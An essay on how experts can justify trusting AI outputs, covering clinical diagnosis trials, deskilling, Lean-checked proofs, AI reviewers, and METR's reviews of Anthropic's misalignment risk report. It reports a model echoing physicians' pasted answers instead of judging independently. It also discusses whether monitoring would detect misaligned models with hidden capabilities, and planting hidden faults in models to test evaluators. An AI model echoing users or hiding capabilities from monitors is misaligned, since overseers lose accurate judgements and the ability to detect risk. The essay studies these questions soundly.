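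In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a preprint by Everett and colleagues, physicians clearly did better with the model than without it. When they answered first and then saw the model's view, their final diagnosis and next steps improved in 36 percent of cases and got worse in 8 percent. But there is no sign that physicians using the model did better than the model alone. The preprint's figure for the model alone is based on 30 responses, too few to show whether the physicians slightly lowered or slightly raised its performance.

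The trial also showed that a model gives a less independent second opinion when it has seen the physician's answers. Physicians pasted their answers in along with each case, and the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time. When the model had not seen any physician's answers, its list fully overlapped with a physician's in only 3 percent of the sampled cases. The model's agreement was therefore partly a repetition of the physician's own answers, not independent confirmation of them. The hospital can avoid this by running the model before anyone enters an opinion.

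*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the question for clinical practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone, and that we learn little about clinical use by comparing AI with physicians. This argument is correct when the law or the hospital requires a physician to make the decision. But a hospital that wants to know whether a physician's check is worth her time has to compare physicians using AI with the model alone.

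Some physicians expect AI to outperform them. In an August 2026 *JAMA* article, summarised by epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues write that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians, or than physicians who control an AI, at five basic cognitive tasks of medicine. GPT-4 is now very old, so the trials' scores for AI alone probably understate what current models can do.

The trials may also understate what physicians can do, because they removed the best source of correct overrulings, which is information the model lacks. Other physicians had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them up, so participants knew nothing about the patients that the model did not. Goh and colleagues note that such cases do not test interviewing patients or collecting information. On the ward, a physician can see that a patient is breathless, or ask what happened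 the last time he took an antibiotic. The hospital would have to measure how often this makes her overrulings right, by recording each one and having someone establish later whether she or the model was right.

### Does relying on a model erode the skill?

Physicians who seldom read a record unaided may get worse at it. Suppose that after two years the physician in the penicillin example still wrongly overrules the model nine times but corrects it only eight times. Together they would make 21 errors, compared with 20 for the model alone. The hospital would not learn this from the model's error rate, which would be unchanged.

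The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where specialists look for polyps on live video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied procedures done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced a system that highlights possible polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these procedures before the system was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards.

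The drop is large enough to worry about, but the study had no comparison centres that never adopted the system, so changes in the patients or the workload may account for it. The AI was not a generative model, and spotting a polyp on a moving image is a different task from comparing a summary with a record. The trials by Goh and Everett could not have detected any loss of skill, since each physician took part for about an hour.

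Some loss of skill may be acceptable. A physician who has become slow at searching through 40 notes, but still notices when a drug does not fit the diagnosis, has kept the more useful skill. To find out which skills are fading, the hospital could ask each physician to read a few randomly chosen records every month before seeing the summaries. This would also give physicians practice, though they would lose the time the summariser saves on those patients.

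### When a proof replaces judgement

In mathematics and parts of programming, an expert can accept the work of a far stronger model without following it. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof and however many attempts failed before it.

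In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which problems are hard for computers. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some way of setting the variables to true or false meets a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The refutation, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), came with a proof that Lean had checked.

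A specialist who wants to know whether the hypothesis is false can skip that proof, but she has to read the formal theorem and the definitions it uses. For instance, the definition of a "step" has to match what a real computer can do in a fixed time. Theorists have known since the 1970s that a machine able to multiply and divide numbers of any length in one step could solve problems like 3-SAT quickly. A theorem about such a machine could be correct and still have no bearing on the hypothesis.

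Small conventions can cause the same trouble. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 1 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Suppose somebody formalises "the summary omits no allergies" as "the number of allergies in the record minus the number in the summary is 0". A summary that leaves out penicillin and invents three other allergies would satisfy this. Lean would accept the proof, because it checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement matches what the hospital meant.

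Once the specialist has checked the statement, her trust passes Jacovi and colleagues' causal test about as well as trust can, because if the proof had contained a gap, Lean would have rejected it and she would not have believed the result. She does not need to trust the model at all, though she still relies on the checking program. It is far simpler than the model, other people can examine it, and Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on.

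Experts also contributed after the machine had checked the proof. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A short proof that people can follow often shows them why a theorem is true, which a certificate of its truth does not do by itself.

Programs can have proofs too. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude, in a project with Theorem, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Such work used to take experts years. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

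The new proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They do not cover larger inputs or show that the library computes the right answers. A security engineer no longer has to look for memory errors in the cases the proofs cover, but she still has to judge whether those are the cases an attacker would use.

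Most summaries, diagnoses and images cannot be formally proved correct because nobody can write down precisely what would make them right. "Gives a fair picture of the patient", for example, is not a formal statement. A hospital could, however, prove that a program copies every entry from the coded allergy list into a summary. But a note such as "came out in a rash after amoxicillin, or possibly the new soap" has to be interpreted before anyone can say what a complete list would contain. Even a perfect copy of the record cannot establish that the patient is allergic, because the record itself may be wrong. Similarly, a diagnosis has to be tested against the patient's body, because it is a claim about that body.

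### AI reviewers

Where there is no proof, experts can still use other models to look for mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several general models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. Without those statements, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

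The 11 systems Litvak ranks clearly shared this weakness. If each had missed errors independently at its own rate, only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped them all, but seven in 100 did. A twelfth reviewer of the same kind would probably not help much with omissions. An expert with a list of what every paper must contain might do better, but Litvak did not test people on the same papers, and physicians also find omissions hard to detect.

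The test also doesn't show how much of the reviewers' output was worth reading. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, many of them presumably repeats. Litvak did not check whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct. Some will have identified real faults in the original papers, and others will have been false alarms that would waste an author's time.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether reviews by two different models catch more errors than two reviews by the model that wrote the work. The test used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85.

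One explanation is that different models have different blind spots, and another is that GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. The overlap in the errors they found partly supports the first explanation: of the 85 errors, both reviewers found 35, only Claude found 21 and only GPT-5.4 found 29. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference could have been due to chance. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

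The comparison may also have underestimated Claude. The material was in Korean, and a program decided whether a comment matched a planted error partly by comparing keywords. In the runs behind these figures, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, so the program may have missed some of the errors Claude caught. Song acknowledges this and did not check the matches by hand. The result is a reason for the hospital to try a second model and measure whether it helps with summaries.

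### What justifies trust in the reviewer?

A physician who cannot judge a model's summary may also be unable to judge a second model that reviews it, but she needs much less trust in the reviewer to act on a warning than to rely on the absence of one. If the reviewer flags a mention of a penicillin reaction in note 14, she can open the note and check without knowing whether the reviewer is reliable, much as the specialists checked disputes raised by an AI verifier.

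When the reviewer reports no problems, the expert has no specific finding to check, so her confidence has to come from evidence about how often the reviewer misses errors. If it never catches a certain kind of omission, a report of no problems is no evidence that such omissions are absent. The hospital can measure its miss rate by planting errors, as it did for its physicians.

Comparing the model with a stronger one leaves open whether the stronger one is right. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova et al., 2026) estimates whether a small model's answer is correct partly from how typical its words are of what a larger "expert" model would produce. The paper states that it does not treat the larger model as an oracle. If both models make the same mistake, the wrong answer will look typical. When the hospital's summariser is already among the strongest models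 available, no larger one exists to compare it with.

So the chain of reviewers has to end in a check that does not depend on another model's opinion, such as a comparison with the full record, a question to the patient, a laboratory test or a proof. Experts are needed for these checks even if they are worse than the model at the task. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease can still order the test that confirms it or rules it out.

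### Outside experts on an AI company's risk report

Experts can't settle some questions about models by checking a record or running a test. One is whether a company's most capable models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that this risk is low for its own models. The argument rests on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is not an independent reviewer because it is one of Anthropic's own models.

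METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this argument in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess is that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or the way it trains its models to behave. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

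METR's reasons for agreeing with Anthropic are more useful than the agreement itself, because they help readers judge whether to trust later models. Trust based on what a model cannot do weakens with each more capable model, while trust based on good safeguards could survive an upgrade. Someone who read only that METR agreed might assume the agreement also applies to next year's models, which the review does not support.

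Jurkovic and colleagues are just as open about their evidence. They based their review, which they call "relatively lightweight", solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and after its feedback the reviewers made only minor wording changes and clarifications and improved some of their methods. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an expert who had read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring more.

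Experts with more access can reach firmer conclusions, but outsiders may find those harder to check. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on METR's word.

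It is harder to say whether they should take its word. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" such claims is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. METR's judgements also lack a track record like a radiologist's, since nobody can compare them with a list of catastrophes that did and did not happen. The closest equivalent to a planted error would be for a developer to deliberately train a hidden fault into a model, then give the model to outside evaluators without telling them what to look for. If they found the fault, that would be some evidence of good judgement, though mostly about faults that people know how to build in.
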